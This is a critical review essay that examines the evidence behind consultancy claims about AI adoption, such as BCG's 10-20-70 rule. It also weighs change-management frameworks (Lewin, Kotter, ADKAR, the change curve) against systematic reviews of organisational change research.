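The trend in the McKinsey survey is more useful than the level. McKinsey asked much the same question in two successive years, so the vagueness of "at least some" matters less when comparing the answers. More organisations scaled AI, but the share of respondents reporting a profit from it stayed flat at 37%. This is evidence against the idea that wider rollout brings profit by itself, though it rests only on respondents' opinions. The result is a little more believable because it is awkward for McKinsey, which advises companies on AI and sells the workflow redesign its consultants recommend.

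### Tracing the 10-20-70 rule

People often cite BCG's 10-20-70 rule to explain these failure rates. The rule began as advice, and the firm was using it by September 2019, before generative AI was on most companies' agendas. In a talk in Mumbai, *How humans and AI can work together to create better businesses*, Duranton (2019) called it a "secret formula" for combining people with AI. According to the transcript on Coconote, 10% of the effort goes into coding algorithms, 20% into building technology around them, and 70% into integrating AI with people and processes. A BCG article by Khodabandeh, Fehling, Duranton and colleagues introduced the same numbers as "a good rule of thumb". The article reported a survey of more than 2,500 executives but did not present the percentages as one of the survey's results.

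Its meaning has changed several times since then. Duranton's percentages were shares of effort. On a page selling its data and analytics work, BCG calls them shares of investment. In 2024 the firm applied them to the difficulties companies face as well as to resources. Iyer (2025), in *Fortune Favors the Bold*, used them to describe what companies focus on "in our experience". By January 2026, BCG was describing them in *What's Driving AI Value* as shares of the value that AI produces.

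The rule's categories also vary between versions. Ernesto Pagano, a BCG senior partner interviewed for PMI's *Why AI Transformation Is 70% People* (2025), divided AI transformation into 10% technology, 20% tools and processes, and 70% people, whereas the usual version includes processes in the 70%. A manager using Pagano's version would therefore budget for redesigning a claims process under the 20% instead of the 70%.

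BCG's best attempt to support the rule with evidence came five years later, when de Bellefonds, Charanya and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 senior executives for *Where's the Value in AI?* and wrote that the results confirmed the firm's "long-held view". Their claim that about 70% of the challenges concern people and processes comes from a list of 17 challenges, 11 of which BCG had put in that group. That is 65% of the list, and the share is the same when each challenge is weighted by how many executives cited it. The result therefore depends heavily on how BCG wrote and sorted the list. The people-and-processes group includes difficulty establishing the return on investment, difficulty making a business case and a lack of specialised AI engineers. A company may struggle to show a return because its staff resist the tool, or because the tool doesn't work very well. If BCG had split "lack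 of accurate/reliable models" into invented facts, slow responses and poor results on unusual cases, the share for algorithms would have gone up.

The other evidence is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how closely each of several factors is associated with an outcome. It assigned 70% of the importance to people and processes, 22% to technology and 8% to algorithms. Change management had the largest weight of any single capability, at 8.4%. But the outcome was whether executives expected AI to bring savings and extra revenue averaging at least 5%, and the same executives had rated their companies' capabilities. An optimistic executive could easily have rated the company highly and also expected gains that large.

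The 70% may also reflect little more than the number of capabilities listed in each category. BCG's survey covered 30 capabilities. The regression chart has two under algorithms and seven under technology, so if the regression used all 30, the other 21 belong to people and processes. If all 30 had mattered equally, the split would have been 7%, 23% and 70%, which is almost identical to the published result.

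None of this shows how companies divide their money. De Bellefonds and colleagues wrote that leading companies follow the rule when allocating resources, but their charts compare only total spending and staffing, without dividing either into the three parts. In BCG's press release, co-author Amanda Luther rounded the people share to two-thirds, which is sensible for a number of this kind.

The rule gives odd results if taken literally as a budget. Suppose a firm pays £100,000 a year for chatbot licences and treats this as its 30% for algorithms and technology. Under the rule, it should spend about £233,000 on people and processes. If staff then use the tool so heavily that the bill rises to £300,000, that amount rises to £700,000, even though staff may need less help than before. Such bills matter, since about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported that running costs had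 limited their organisation's use of AI. A hospital building its own diagnostic system might instead find 30% far too little, because it would need thousands of carefully labelled scans.

BCG sells help with people and processes, so it has a commercial reason to favor a large share for them. It also has a division that builds AI software, so it would earn something from a different split too. The underlying idea that companies neglect training and the redesign of work could be right even though nobody has measured the percentages.

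### Blaming people for poor results

Prosci, the firm that sells ADKAR, surveyed 1,107 professionals about AI and attributed most of the shortfalls to people. That result suits a company that trains people through change, but the larger problem is that surveys are much more useful for recording whether staff use a tool well, or at all, than for finding out why they don't.

One of NANDA's interviews shows why low usage is hard to interpret. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she found the firm's tool rigid and its output worse. In a usage report she would appear as an employee who had not adopted the new system, and a change manager might send her on a course, although she believed she had chosen the better product.

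Respondents to NANDA's survey rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier to scaling up AI, followed by concerns about output quality. Both barriers may often apply to the same person. Challapally and colleagues blamed tools that do not learn, but a change management firm could have used the same ratings to blame resistance. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they measure how often people met each barrier, not how much damage it did.

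Surveys like Prosci's are still useful for finding which complaints are common and where to look first. To learn whether the problem is the staff or the tool, a company could give some of the people who avoid the tool a different one for the same task, and give others more training on the original. If the first group starts using the new tool and the second still avoids the original, more training is unlikely to fix the problem.

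## Lewin, Kotter, ADKAR and the change curve

Companies that see their staff as the obstacle often look for a framework to persuade them. Four of the best known have different origins. Kurt Lewin's three steps began as a psychologist's theory of group behaviour, John Kotter's eight steps as a professor's observations of companies, and Prosci's ADKAR as a consultant's model. The change curve began with interviews with dying patients.

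### Lewin's three steps

In the textbook version of psychologist Kurt Lewin's model, managers unfreeze an organisation by loosening its habits, make the change, and then refreeze it so that the new habits last. Weick and Quinn (1999) called these stages a "generic recipe" for organisational development, a field that grew out of Lewin's work. Schein (1995), in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory in the Field and in the Classroom*, built a model of "managed learning" on Lewin's ideas.

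In *Unfreezing change as three steps*, Cummings, Bridgman and Brown (2016) compared what Lewin wrote with later accounts and concluded that he never developed a three-step model of change. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Researchers uncover truth behind a popular change management theory*, other writers built the model around a short summary in one of his last articles, published in 1947. In that article, Lewin wrote that a successful change includes unfreezing the present level "if necessary", moving to a new level, and freezing group life at that level.

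Burnes (2019), in *The Origins of Lewin's Three Step Model of Change*, replied that only the labels were new in 1947. Since the 1920s Lewin had been working on the idea that behaviour stays stable while opposing forces on it balance. In a factory, the wish for more money pushes output up and the strain of working harder holds it down. A manager can raise output by adding pressure or reducing the strain, and Lewin thought reducing the strain was usually preferable.

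Burnes has the stronger argument about the word "never", since Lewin headed a section of the 1947 article "Changing as Three Steps". But Burnes also accepts that the usual textbook diagram is not Lewin's, and calls the surviving version watered down, without most of Lewin's theory or his insistence on democratic participation. Lewin had developed the approach mainly to resolve social conflict, such as racism. His experiments also tested a narrower claim than the three-stage model. When he tried to get mothers to give their children more fresh milk, for example, he tested whether a group decision changed behaviour more lastingly than other methods. A result in favour of group decisions doesn't show that companies must unfreeze before they change.

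### Kotter's steps and Prosci's ADKAR

Kotter set out eight errors in his 1995 article and turned them into eight stages in a book the following year. In these stages, leaders create a sense of urgency, form a guiding coalition (a group with enough power to lead the change), develop a vision, communicate it, and empower employees to act on it. Leaders then produce short-term wins, use those wins to make further changes, and anchor the new ways of working in the company's culture.

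Kotter based the article on the 100 or so companies described earlier, but in the book's preface he called it an analysis of dozens of initiatives over fifteen years. A Virginia government library's summary of the article calls the work a "ten-year study", which suggests a more systematic method than he claimed. He said in the preface that he had not tried to cite evidence from other sources and was reporting what he had "seen, heard, and concluded". The book also states that successful transformation is 70 to 90 per cent leadership and 10 to 30 per cent management. Kotter cited two of the book's own diagrams for this, so the percentages have even less evidence behind them than BCG's 10-20-70 rule.

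One of Kotter's examples shows how hard it is to prove the model wrong. He asked the top twelve officers in a division of a manufacturing firm to rate their progress, and they put themselves at 80% on urgency, 40% on the coalition, 70% on the vision and 5% on the last two steps. Their progress had slowed, and they blamed corporate headquarters, whose key people had not fully joined the coalition. Kotter concluded that the division had moved on too early, but headquarters may have just thought the plan was bad. Any unfinished change will have a low score somewhere, so the model can explain every stalled project after the event.

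Jeff Hiatt, the consultant who founded Prosci, set out ADKAR in a 2006 book. Its five elements, from awareness to reinforcement, describe what each employee needs, whereas Kotter's steps describe what leaders do. Prosci's wider advice comes from surveys of practitioners, which grew from 102 participants in 1998 to 1,778 in 2018 (Anderson and Creasey, 2023, *Highlights and Insights*). In every edition, Prosci asks what contributed most to success, and the recurring answers become its seven best practices, as Creasey explains in *Explore the Levels of Change Management*. A practice could easily top this list even if managers also follow it on failed projects.

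### The change curve

The change curve comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's 1969 book *On Death and Dying*, which described five stages in patients facing death: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based the stages on interviews that she had not designed to test whether each patient went through them in order. Other people later applied the stages to bereavement, and then to employees whose jobs were changing. In a common seven-stage management version, morale falls through shock, denial, frustration and depression, then recovers as staff experiment with the change, decide to accept it and make it part of their work.

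Bereavement researchers have found little support for fixed stages. In 2007 Paul Maciejewski and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 233 bereaved people followed for up to two years after a death. Acceptance was the most common response throughout, although the stage theory predicts that disbelief dominates at first. Yearning was the strongest negative response. When the researchers put each feeling on the same scale, the feelings did peak in the predicted order, so the theory may describe a faint pattern in the average, but it is a poor guide to any one person. In 2002 George Bonanno and colleagues reported on about 200 older people interviewed before and after the death of a spouse, and nearly half had shown little depression at any point.

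Even a sound theory of grief would need separate evidence before managers applied it to workplace changes such as new expenses software. Using the curve can also do harm by giving managers a reason to discount what staff tell them. If a nurse objects that an AI tool leaves allergies out of patient summaries, a manager who expects the frustration stage may wait for her to get over it.

The separate claim that performance dips during a change has somewhat more support. Elrod and Tippett (2002), in *The "death valley" of change*, compared models from many disciplines and found that most followed Lewin's three phases and included a loss of capability in the middle. They also reported a test in one organisation. Burnes counts the agreement among these models as support for Lewin, but that support is weaker because the models were not all developed independently. Elrod and Tippett traced how later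 models had evolved from earlier ones.

### Where the frameworks contradict one another

In *Successful Organizational Change*, Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018) compared seven popular models, including Lewin's, Kotter's and ADKAR. Most include a vision, communication and some way of making the change last, but the models differ on how to begin, how fast to go and who should lead. Two of the models in the table are less famous, one by Michael Beer, who later co-wrote the claim that 70% of changes fail, and one by the consultant Arnold Judson.

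| Framework | How to begin | Pace | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotter's eight steps | Create urgency | Fast, with crises and very high targets | 5 to 50 people whom top management trusts, without pessimists who spread mistrust |
| Beer's six steps | Diagnose the problem jointly with staff | As fast as managers' readiness and resources allow | Managers and others, including people who can represent dissatisfied staff |
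| Judson's five steps | Analyse the organisation and plan | Slow until staff accept the change, then faster | Whoever proposed the change only advises, and small groups of staff may design it |
| Hiatt's ADKAR | Make staff aware of the need for change, without overselling its urgency | Cautious if resources are short | A group that includes top management |

These differences would matter in an AI rollout. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers hardly use a new AI tool. A manager following Beer would ask them why, and might learn that the tool often misreads policy numbers. A manager following Kotter might start by telling them that competitors are pulling ahead. Kotter does say that successful efforts begin when people look hard at the company's market position and finances, but this diagnoses the company's need to change and would not reveal what is wrong with the tool.

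Kotter and Judson disagree about pace mainly in the early months of a change, when Judson would give staff time to get used to the idea and Kotter would try to shake them out of their complacency. Even Kotter, who wants pressure from the start, warns that a change can take five to ten years to sink into a company's culture.

Writers disagree about what Lewin meant by unfreezing. Stouten and colleagues think he was calling for anxiety that employees can turn into motivation, which brings him close to Kotter. Burnes quotes his preference for removing obstacles, which would make him nearly Kotter's opposite. A manager could therefore claim to be following Lewin either by making staff anxious or by removing obstacles such as faulty software.

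Prosci's sales brochure *Can you afford for your change to fail?* (2026) calls the firm's methodology "proven". The word is hard to justify for any of these sequences while their rivals recommend a different order. More than one could be right, since one order may suit a company in crisis and another a healthy one. But if researchers had proved that one order works best in general, they would also have refuted the others.

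### What direct tests exist

Appelbaum, Habashy and colleagues (2012) provide the most direct review of Kotter's model in *Back to the future*. They searched 15 years of published work for evidence on each of the eight steps and found support for most of them. They found no formal study of the whole model, and suggested that it is popular more because of its usable format than because of any scientific consensus on its results. They found no evidence against the model and recommended it, mainly for planning.

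A lack of evidence against a model is weak support for it if researchers have never tested it. Evidence for the separate steps also doesn't show that they should be done in the model's order.

Later work did little to fill the gap. In *Using Kotter's Eight Stage Process to manage an organisational change*, Pollack and Pollack (2014) studied the process in use and noted that little research critically questions whether such techniques work. In 2018, Stouten and colleagues wrote that, of the seven models in their own review, the only direct empirical study was the review by Appelbaum and colleagues. The 200 student cases described earlier come closer to a comparison, and most of the successful changes in them had not used all eight steps.

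Another objection comes from the U.S. Army War College, where students read Kotter's book. Graduates who return to the military bureaucracy often find the steps difficult to apply and sometimes counterproductive, because they lack the influence over top leaders that the model depends on. This evidence comes from experience rather than a test of the model, but it is a useful warning for civil servants who use the model in a government AI plan.

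### Prosci's correlations

Prosci (2007) reported that 88% of projects with excellent change management met or exceeded their objectives, against 17% of those with poor change management. Prosci slides on a North Dakota government website give the success rate as 13% for poor change management, 39% for fair, 73% for good and 88% for excellent. The firm's 2026 brochure, citing the 2023 edition of its survey, gives 15% for poor and 93% for excellent.

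The gap has stayed wide for years, but a flaw repeated in every Prosci survey would also produce a steady result. The same project leaders and change management practitioners rate the quality of the change management and report whether the project met its objectives. Knowing the outcome can bias their memory of how the change was managed, as it may have biased Kotter's.

Rating change management after the outcome is known could create a gap of about the same size even if change management had no effect. Suppose 100 projects receive the same quality of change management, and 50 succeed for other reasons. Looking back on the successful projects, 40 practitioners call the change management excellent and 10 call it poor. On the failed ones, 10 call it excellent and 40 call it poor. The survey would then show an 80% success rate for projects rated excellent and 20% for those rated poor.

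Good training and good results may also occur together because a well-funded project with a competent manager is likely to have both. A project that is going well also has time for workshops that a struggling one would cancel. In some projects, "met objectives" may be little more than one person's opinion. Anderson and Creasey reported that the most common reason practitioners had not defined success, at 40%, was a lack of agreement on goals.

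The correlations also don't test ADKAR. They compare good change management with bad, whichever method the respondents used, so they are no more evidence for ADKAR than for Kotter's steps. In Prosci's 2023 survey, fewer than 70% of participants said they followed a formal methodology, so Prosci could at least compare their results with those of the rest. A stronger study would have an outsider rate the change management before anyone knew the outcome, and take the outcome from project records.

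The brochure offers case studies instead. In one, Microsoft's investor relations team used ADKAR while moving to a new platform for publishing its earnings, and the release went out with no technical issues. ADKAR may have helped, but the people who built and tested the platform probably deserve at least as much credit for the lack of technical issues.

### Whether AI breaks the models

Some practitioners now argue that AI has made these frameworks obsolete, because the tools change so quickly that an organisation never settles. The UK Department for Business and Trade gave a similar reason for preferring ADKAR to Lewin. Moran (2025), in *Change Management in the Chaotic AI Environment*, a guide from the American non-profit Public Health Foundation, warns that what an organisation changes today "may be out of date tomorrow". Kotter drew the opposite conclusion in the preface to the 2012 edition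 of his book, writing that it had become more relevant because the speed of change kept increasing. Neither Moran nor Kotter tested their claims.

The critics have a point about timing. Kotter expects compelling evidence of progress within 12 to 24 months, and a supplier may have replaced the AI model several times by then. An employee who completed ADKAR's knowledge and ability steps for a tool in March may need to relearn parts of it in June. ADKAR allows managers to repeat those steps, but a one-off training budget might not cover the repetition.

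The complaint that nothing refreezes is less convincing, at least against Lewin himself. He wrote that "group life is never without change" and compared a stable group to a river, whose water keeps changing while its speed and direction stay the same. By freezing he meant protecting a new level of behaviour from relapse, if only for a desired period. For example, a law firm could keep its staff in the habit of checking every citation an AI tool produces through ten versions of the software. Some textbooks have softened the term for this or a similar reason. In *Organizational Change*, Deszca, Ingols and Cawsey (2019) suggest "re-gell" as more appropriate.

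The argument also depends on the frameworks having worked before AI, which nobody has shown. The replacements are not very different either. Moran recommends nine steps, including finding out how the organisation already uses AI, setting goals, forming an adoption team, communicating clearly, training staff and monitoring results. One of the guide's worksheets even proposes a guiding coalition. The advice is sensible, but most of it would fit into the older models, and Moran gives no evidence that organisations using the nine steps do better.

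Moran departs from the change curve mainly by suggesting that workers may benefit from skipping its first four stages. If people can skip these stages on request, the stages are not a fixed part of human psychology, and managers have no reason to plan around the curve.

### The reply that frameworks are checklists

Defenders of the frameworks can answer most of these criticisms by saying that the frameworks are checklists, not scientific theories. A pilot's checklist stops a busy person from forgetting something, even though it doesn't explain how an aircraft flies. Similarly, a manager who has never led a change may benefit from a reminder to explain the reasons and train the staff. Appelbaum and colleagues see Kotter's model in roughly this way, and Judson accepted that no single approach could cover every situation.

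The best argument for using the frameworks is that they can serve as reminder lists, but this doesn't support some of the claims made for them. A reminder list doesn't need a fixed order, whereas Kotter wrote that starting the steps in any other order "rarely works well". The argument also gives managers no reason to pay for one list over another, or to expect the success rates in Prosci's brochure.

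Checklists can also leave things out. Stouten and colleagues note that ADKAR is the only one of the seven models with a separate step for learning, and that Beer's is unusual in telling managers to monitor the change and adjust it. ADKAR has no step for forming a coalition. A department planning an AI rollout could fill these gaps by combining the lists, though the combined list would be longer.

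Even with a longer list, managers would need to check which items help and which can backfire before following it. Failing to celebrate a short-term win probably does little damage, but creating a crisis to motivate an overworked team might do more.

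## What systematic reviews found, claim by claim

Few of the hundreds of studies of organisational change can show which items on these lists help and which can backfire. In *Difficult but Doable*, Barends, Janssen and colleagues (2014) defended their assessment of 563 studies of change interventions, which they had sorted by internal validity. Only 17 of the studies (3%) were cohort studies, which follow people who go through a change alongside people who don't. Another 14 (2%) were case-control studies, which start from an outcome, such as high sales, and look back for what the successful units did differently.

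Evans (2020), in *Improving Evidence Quality for Organisational Change Management through Open Science*, reports that only 10 studies assigned participants at random and measured them before and after the change. About 77% used weak designs, such as case studies and one-time surveys. Like the Copilot evaluations, one-time surveys can't show which of two linked things caused the other.

### A dispute about standards

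The *Journal of Applied Behavioral Science*, which published the assessment, also published three commentaries on it. According to the reply by Barends and colleagues, Michael Beer (co-author of the claim that 70% of changes fail), as well as Schwartz and Stensaker, took the ranking of research designs to mean that case studies and interviews are poor research. Barends and colleagues answered that they had ranked designs only for testing whether an intervention works and how well. Interviews can be a good way to learn how a change unfolded or how staff felt about it. Woodman, in the third commentary, noted that a study doesn't need measurements beforehand if the intervention is assigned at random, and Barends and colleagues conceded this smaller point.

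All the commentators stressed how hard it is to run experiments in organisations. Barends and colleagues agreed, but compared this defence to a chef telling a disappointed customer that soufflés are difficult to make, when "the soufflé is still flat". They are right on the point that matters to a planner, that a case study doesn't become evidence of cause just because a better study was impractical.

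Barends and colleagues suggested more case-control studies, since most organisations already keep records of absence, complaints and output. A firm could compare the ten departments where output rose most after an AI rollout with ten where it stayed flat, checking how managers had introduced the tool in each. In their example, researchers questioned 65 people who had had a first stroke and 103 others of the same age group, and found that organisational change was associated with a higher risk of stroke. (Barends and colleagues mistakenly call the illness heart failure.) They accept that this can't prove change causes illness, which is the usual weakness of case-control studies. People recovering from a stroke may also search their memories harder for a cause.

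Experiments seem more feasible than the commentators feared. Eden (2017) reviewed field experiments in organisations to show how much more researchers could do with them. Evans also wants researchers to adopt open science, which means repeating one another's studies, sharing data, and publishing hypotheses and methods before starting, known as pre-registration. Pre-registration would discourage researchers from studying a change and then fitting Kotter's steps to it. When six large projects repeated research from 190 psychology papers, the original effect appeared again in 47% of the attempts. Researchers so rarely repeat studies of organisational change that nobody knows the equivalent figure.

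Barends and colleagues advise managers to use the best evidence available in the meantime, because some evidence is better than none. Evans objects that practitioners can justify almost any approach that way, and expects evidence-based change management to help only when the evidence improves. A department that has to introduce new software in March can't wait for better evidence, but it could demand more evidence for practices that might do more harm. Asking supervisors to check each week how staff are getting on takes little effort and is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas telling staff that their jobs depend on the software could lead good people to resign.

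### Two reviews of the popular claims

Two teams have judged the popular claims one by one. For *Reconsidering Change Management* (2017), Steven ten Have, Wouter ten Have, Anne-Bregje Huijsmans and Maarten Otto ran a rapid evidence assessment, a quicker form of systematic review, on each of 18 common assumptions. They searched for studies of each assumption, judged how rigorous the methods were, and rated the assumption by the strength of the evidence.

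According to the HPO Center's review of the book, the team found strong evidence for five of the 18 claims. These concern a clear vision, trust in the leader, support from supervisors, a fair process, and goals combined with feedback. The other 13 were either unsubstantiated, meaning they had little or no evidence, or inconclusive, often because the result depended on context. The review's text counts seven unsubstantiated and six inconclusive claims, but its table lists six unsubstantiated and seven inconclusive.

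The HPO Center's reviewer also wrote that organisations pay consultants for "something that does not work". That goes further than the verdicts, because a claim can be unsubstantiated simply because nobody has studied it properly. Ten Have, Graamans and ten Have likewise concluded in *Reconsidering Essentials of Organization Development* that some of the 18 assumptions were untenable. That word may be fair for sweeping claims, such as that people never change without urgency, but a milder version could still be true.

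Stouten and colleagues searched two databases for research published since 1990, got 1,403 and 820 results, and kept 82 unique articles. They used these articles, earlier reviews and general research on behaviour at work to assess ten steps drawn from the seven popular frameworks. They classed each step as well supported, mixed or little studied, but did not score each study on a fixed scale.

The two reviews are not fully independent. Stouten and colleagues used the ten Have assessments as one of their sources, and Rousseau later co-wrote guidance with Steven ten Have. Where the reviews agree, it is partly because they draw on the same evidence. The table compares them on ten claims.

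| Claim | *Reconsidering Change Management* | Stouten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People will not change without a sense of urgency | Unsubstantiated | Not supported, and can backfire |
| Change needs a powerful guiding coalition | Inconclusive | Hardly studied |
| A clear vision is essential | Substantiated | Supported, with little research on what makes a vision work |
| Goals with feedback are a powerful tool | Substantiated | Supported |
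| Successful change needs trust in the leader | Substantiated | Supported |
| Supervisors' support is critical | Substantiated | Supported |
| A fair process is important | Substantiated | Supported |
| Transformational leaders manage change better than transactional ones | Unsubstantiated | No verdict |
| Financial incentives encourage change | Unsubstantiated | Supported alongside training and practice |
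| Changing a culture is slow and difficult | Inconclusive | No verdict, but many changes don't need a new culture |

### Urgency and the guiding coalition

Stouten and colleagues think that creating urgency can do damage. They cite research showing that threat can make people fearful and rigid, and that people reject impossible targets or cut corners to reach them. Urgency also adds pressure on staff who may already be strained by the change. A study of more than 90,000 workers found that organisational change itself led to greater use of stress-related medication.

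Managers often create urgency by warning that competitors are pulling ahead. People tend to react less negatively to a change they see as inevitable, but when they feel threatened from outside, they may defend existing arrangements more strongly. Warnings about competitors could therefore make staff more attached to the old system.

All this evidence is indirect. Stouten and colleagues cite no study that compared changes launched with urgency to similar changes launched without it. The claim that urgency is necessary has no support, and a single group that changed without it would refute the claim. The milder claim that some urgency helps is untested. Rousseau and ten Have warn that creating urgency often backfires, but whether this happens often is also untested.

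Giving staff a good reason for a change has better support. Employees who believe they understand the reason, and find it meaningful, tend to view the change more favourably. They also react better when the change looks planned. For example, a hospital could give its secretaries a reason and a date by telling them that their dictation software will lose technical support in June. Telling them that AI will overtake anyone who hesitates would mainly worry them. Kotter's "urgency" could cover both messages, which is one reason the claim is hard to test.

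Researchers have hardly studied the guiding coalition. Stouten and colleagues found only qualitative case studies. Ten Have's team therefore split the idea into parts that researchers had studied, such as members' credibility, formal power and expertise, but still rated the claim inconclusive.

The best evidence concerns who should spread a change. In a controlled experiment in 2000, Lam and Schaubroeck trained employees as change agents. Those whose opinions already carried weight with colleagues promoted the change more effectively than those chosen at random. Other studies suggest that staff respond better to changes led by their own managers than to changes led from further away. Kotter looks for a different quality in his coalition, the trust of top management. An insurer might do better to train the claims handler whom colleagues ask for help than one who is better known to the director.

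The right person to promote a change may also depend on the change. Battilana and Casciaro found in 2012 that employees with strong ties to their peers were well placed to promote a change that fitted existing practice. Gaps in a person's network could be an advantage when the change broke sharply with existing practice, because that person looks more widely for information.

### Vision, goals and feedback

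The evidence for a shared vision comes largely from research on shared goals. Stouten and colleagues report that when ten Have's team compared features of teams, a shared vision had more effect than communication or support for innovation. It is much less clear what a good vision contains. Some experts want it broad enough to appeal to everyone, while others want it to tell employees what their roles will be, and Stouten and colleagues found little research to settle this. In a 2010 study, a leader's vision of staff taking more initiative worked better with employees who were open to change and confident that they could act on it, so a vision may have the least effect on the employees a manager most wants to persuade.

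Rousseau and ten Have illustrate vision with Paul O'Neill, who led the aluminium company Alcoa under the slogan "Becoming the Best Company in the World". Like Kotter's evidence, this example doesn't rule out that companies with equally grand slogans did badly. Their practical advice is easier to check. They suggest presenting the vision to whole departments rather than emailing it, then checking what percentage of staff can explain it.

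Of the practices in the table, goals with feedback have the clearest link to performance. Meta-analyses have found that groups with goals perform better, and a 2011 meta-analysis by Kleingeld and colleagues found that goals focused on the group's shared interests helped the group more than goals focused on members' own results. For example, if each claims handler has a personal target, handlers may leave the difficult cases for their colleagues. Much of this research concerns ordinary work, so a team being reorganised may respond differently.

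Rousseau and ten Have also separate learning goals, such as the percentage of staff who have mastered a skill, from performance goals, such as better customer ratings. For a complex change, they advise starting with learning goals. A firm that demands 20% more cases a week in the month it installs an AI tool would be starting with a performance goal, and its staff might well return to the method they know. Usage targets are risky too, because if managers count log-ins, staff can log in every morning and then ignore the tool.

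The value of feedback depends on what managers do with it. A team that reports the same fault every week and never sees it fixed will probably stop reporting.

### Trust, supervisors and fairness

Employees who trust their leaders are more likely to believe the stated reasons for a change and to be ready for it. But the studies mostly show an association, and the cause could run in either direction. Staff may trust a manager because earlier changes went well, and Stouten and colleagues note that past successes also make people more favourable to the next change. A leader can't create that history just before a launch, but where earlier changes went badly, Stouten and colleagues advise separating the new change from them and taking credible steps to reduce fear.

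Employees also tend to be more committed to a change when their managers support them through it. This support may matter more when changes come often. In a 2013 study, Carter and colleagues found that a good relationship with a leader was more closely associated with helpful behaviour beyond the job description when change was frequent. The study wasn't about AI, but the finding is relevant to AI tools because suppliers update them repeatedly.

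Rousseau and ten Have distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns who gains and who loses, from procedural fairness, which concerns consistent rules and a chance to speak up. A third kind, interpersonal fairness, means treating people with respect. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) pooled 493 independent samples and found that employees who felt fairly treated tended to do their tasks better and help others more. Trust and commitment to the organisation partly explained the connection. The meta-analysis covers work in general, not organisational change, but it is useful because it includes performance.

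One of the few effect sizes in this field comes from a 2003 review by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, which found that employees were 43% less likely to retaliate when they received an explanation. If 20 employees in 100 would otherwise have retaliated, about 11 would do so after an explanation. Studies of layoffs, pay cuts and office relocations reached similar conclusions.

A vague or unreasonable explanation can leave people feeling more unfairly treated than no explanation at all. Stouten and colleagues also report that excuses, which tell staff there was no other option, work better than justifications, which argue that the decision was right. By that finding, "the supplier is withdrawing the old system", if true, should work better than "the new system is good for the company".

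A fair process does not reassure everyone equally. In a field study and an experiment, van Knippenberg and colleagues found that employees who identified strongly with their organisation cared more about how managers carried out a change, while those who identified less with it cared more about what they would gain or lose. A well-run consultation might therefore do little to reassure an agency worker who expects to lose the job anyway.

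### Leadership style, money and culture

Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision and appeal to their values, while transactional leaders set expectations and reward or correct staff. Ten Have's team did not find good evidence that the transformational style is better for managing change. The team endorsed vision, which is a large part of the transformational style, but also goal setting and feedback, which belong mainly to the transactional style. If both styles include something useful, a comparison may not favour either.

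The team also found no good support for the claim that change requires leaders with strong emotional intelligence. Evans attributes part of the problem in that research to weak theory and unreliable measures. The evidence for competence is stronger. Where managers handle change effectively, implementation tends to go better, and staff report less stress and scepticism. A 2010 study found that leaders with strong task skills spent more time mobilising people and evaluating progress, while those with strong social skills spent more time on communication. Stouten and colleagues therefore recommend having several leaders with complementary skills.

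The two reviews seem to contradict each other on financial incentives, but both could be right. Ten Have's team rated the claim that incentives effectively encourage change and improve performance as unsubstantiated. Stouten and colleagues recommend rewards alongside measures such as building skills and giving people chances to practise. A bonus for using an AI tool might encourage an employee who has been trained to check its answers, but it won't help one who doesn't know how. Incentives can also reward the wrong thing, as when a company says it wants teamwork but pays for individual results.

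Ten Have's team rated as inconclusive both the claim that culture is slow and difficult to change and the claim that it is related to performance. Stouten and colleagues point out that many changes don't require staff to adopt new values. A 2011 study by Kim and colleagues found that employees who were committed to their organisation were very likely to follow a new practice once it became routine, even if they had not supported it at first. For example, a company that wants staff to record AI use in a shared log may only need to add a box to an existing form.

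Much of the disagreement between the reviews comes from the wording of the claims. Ten Have's team tested strong statements, such as that a practice is "key" or "needed", while Stouten and colleagues mostly asked whether a practice helps. The difference is particularly clear for participation. Ten Have's team rated the claim that it is the "key" to success as unsubstantiated, while Stouten and colleagues recommend it. Stouten and colleagues also drew more widely on research about ordinary work, so they could find support for a practice that nobody had tested in a planned change.

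### Research since 2018

Some later research improves on one-time surveys by tracking staff over time. *Change in unit-level job attitudes following strategic interventions*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 137 such studies, compares attitudes before, during and after a change. Job attitudes rose during changes that invested in people. They fell during cost-cutting changes such as restructuring and stayed lower afterwards, which doesn't fit the change curve, in which morale dips and then recovers. Companies that cut costs may have been in trouble already, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the change.

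The finding also suggests that the purpose of a change may matter as much as how managers present it. A council could buy the same AI transcription tool to cut ten posts or to spare social workers typing. Good communication might soften staff's reaction to the first plan, but it probably wouldn't make them feel the same way about it as they would about the second.

Personality also matters. In *Disposition activation during organizational change*, Gonzalez, Portocarrero and Ekema pooled data from 154 articles to examine how two groups of traits, a positive view of oneself and tolerance of risk, affect responses such as resistance, stress and job satisfaction. Managers can't easily change people's personalities before a rollout, but Stouten and colleagues suggest that such tendencies partly reflect the job. People with more control over their work may become readier to change it.

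Kamarova, Gagné and colleagues (2024) combined research on organisational change with research on individual behaviour, such as smoking, diet and exercise, in *Integrating behavior and organizational change literatures to uncover crucial psychological mechanisms*. They argue that behaviour research has sounder designs because it borrows methods from clinical trials. They collected 26 practices and 21 psychological mechanisms from the two fields, then reduced the mechanisms to three, including mastery (the sense of being able to do something) and meaning (the sense that it is worth doing).

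Their model depends on internalisation, the process by which people come to hold a value as their own. At the least internalised end, an employee acts only to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Further along, the employee acts because the task seems important, and at the far end because it is enjoyable. Meta-analyses of health behaviour support the idea that people who have internalised a reason to change are more likely to do so and to keep it up. This may explain the weak evidence on financial incentives, since a person who acts for a bonus may stop when it ends.

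The model is a useful guide to what might work, but it still needs testing as a whole. Kamarova and colleagues did not attempt a full systematic review. Their search for behaviour change returned 68,359 results in one database, and they stopped reading when they no longer found new theories. Health research may also transfer poorly to offices, because people who give up smoking have usually chosen to, whereas employees may have to change when their employer switches off the old software.

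### Commitment and performance

Most research on individuals measures what employees think and feel. Stouten and colleagues found that commitment to the change was the central outcome, and others include stress, readiness and intention to leave. *Are We Really Studying Organizational Change* (2026) urges scholars to check whether what they call change matches what they study. A single survey of staff in the middle of a project records their opinions of the change but can't show whether anything changed.

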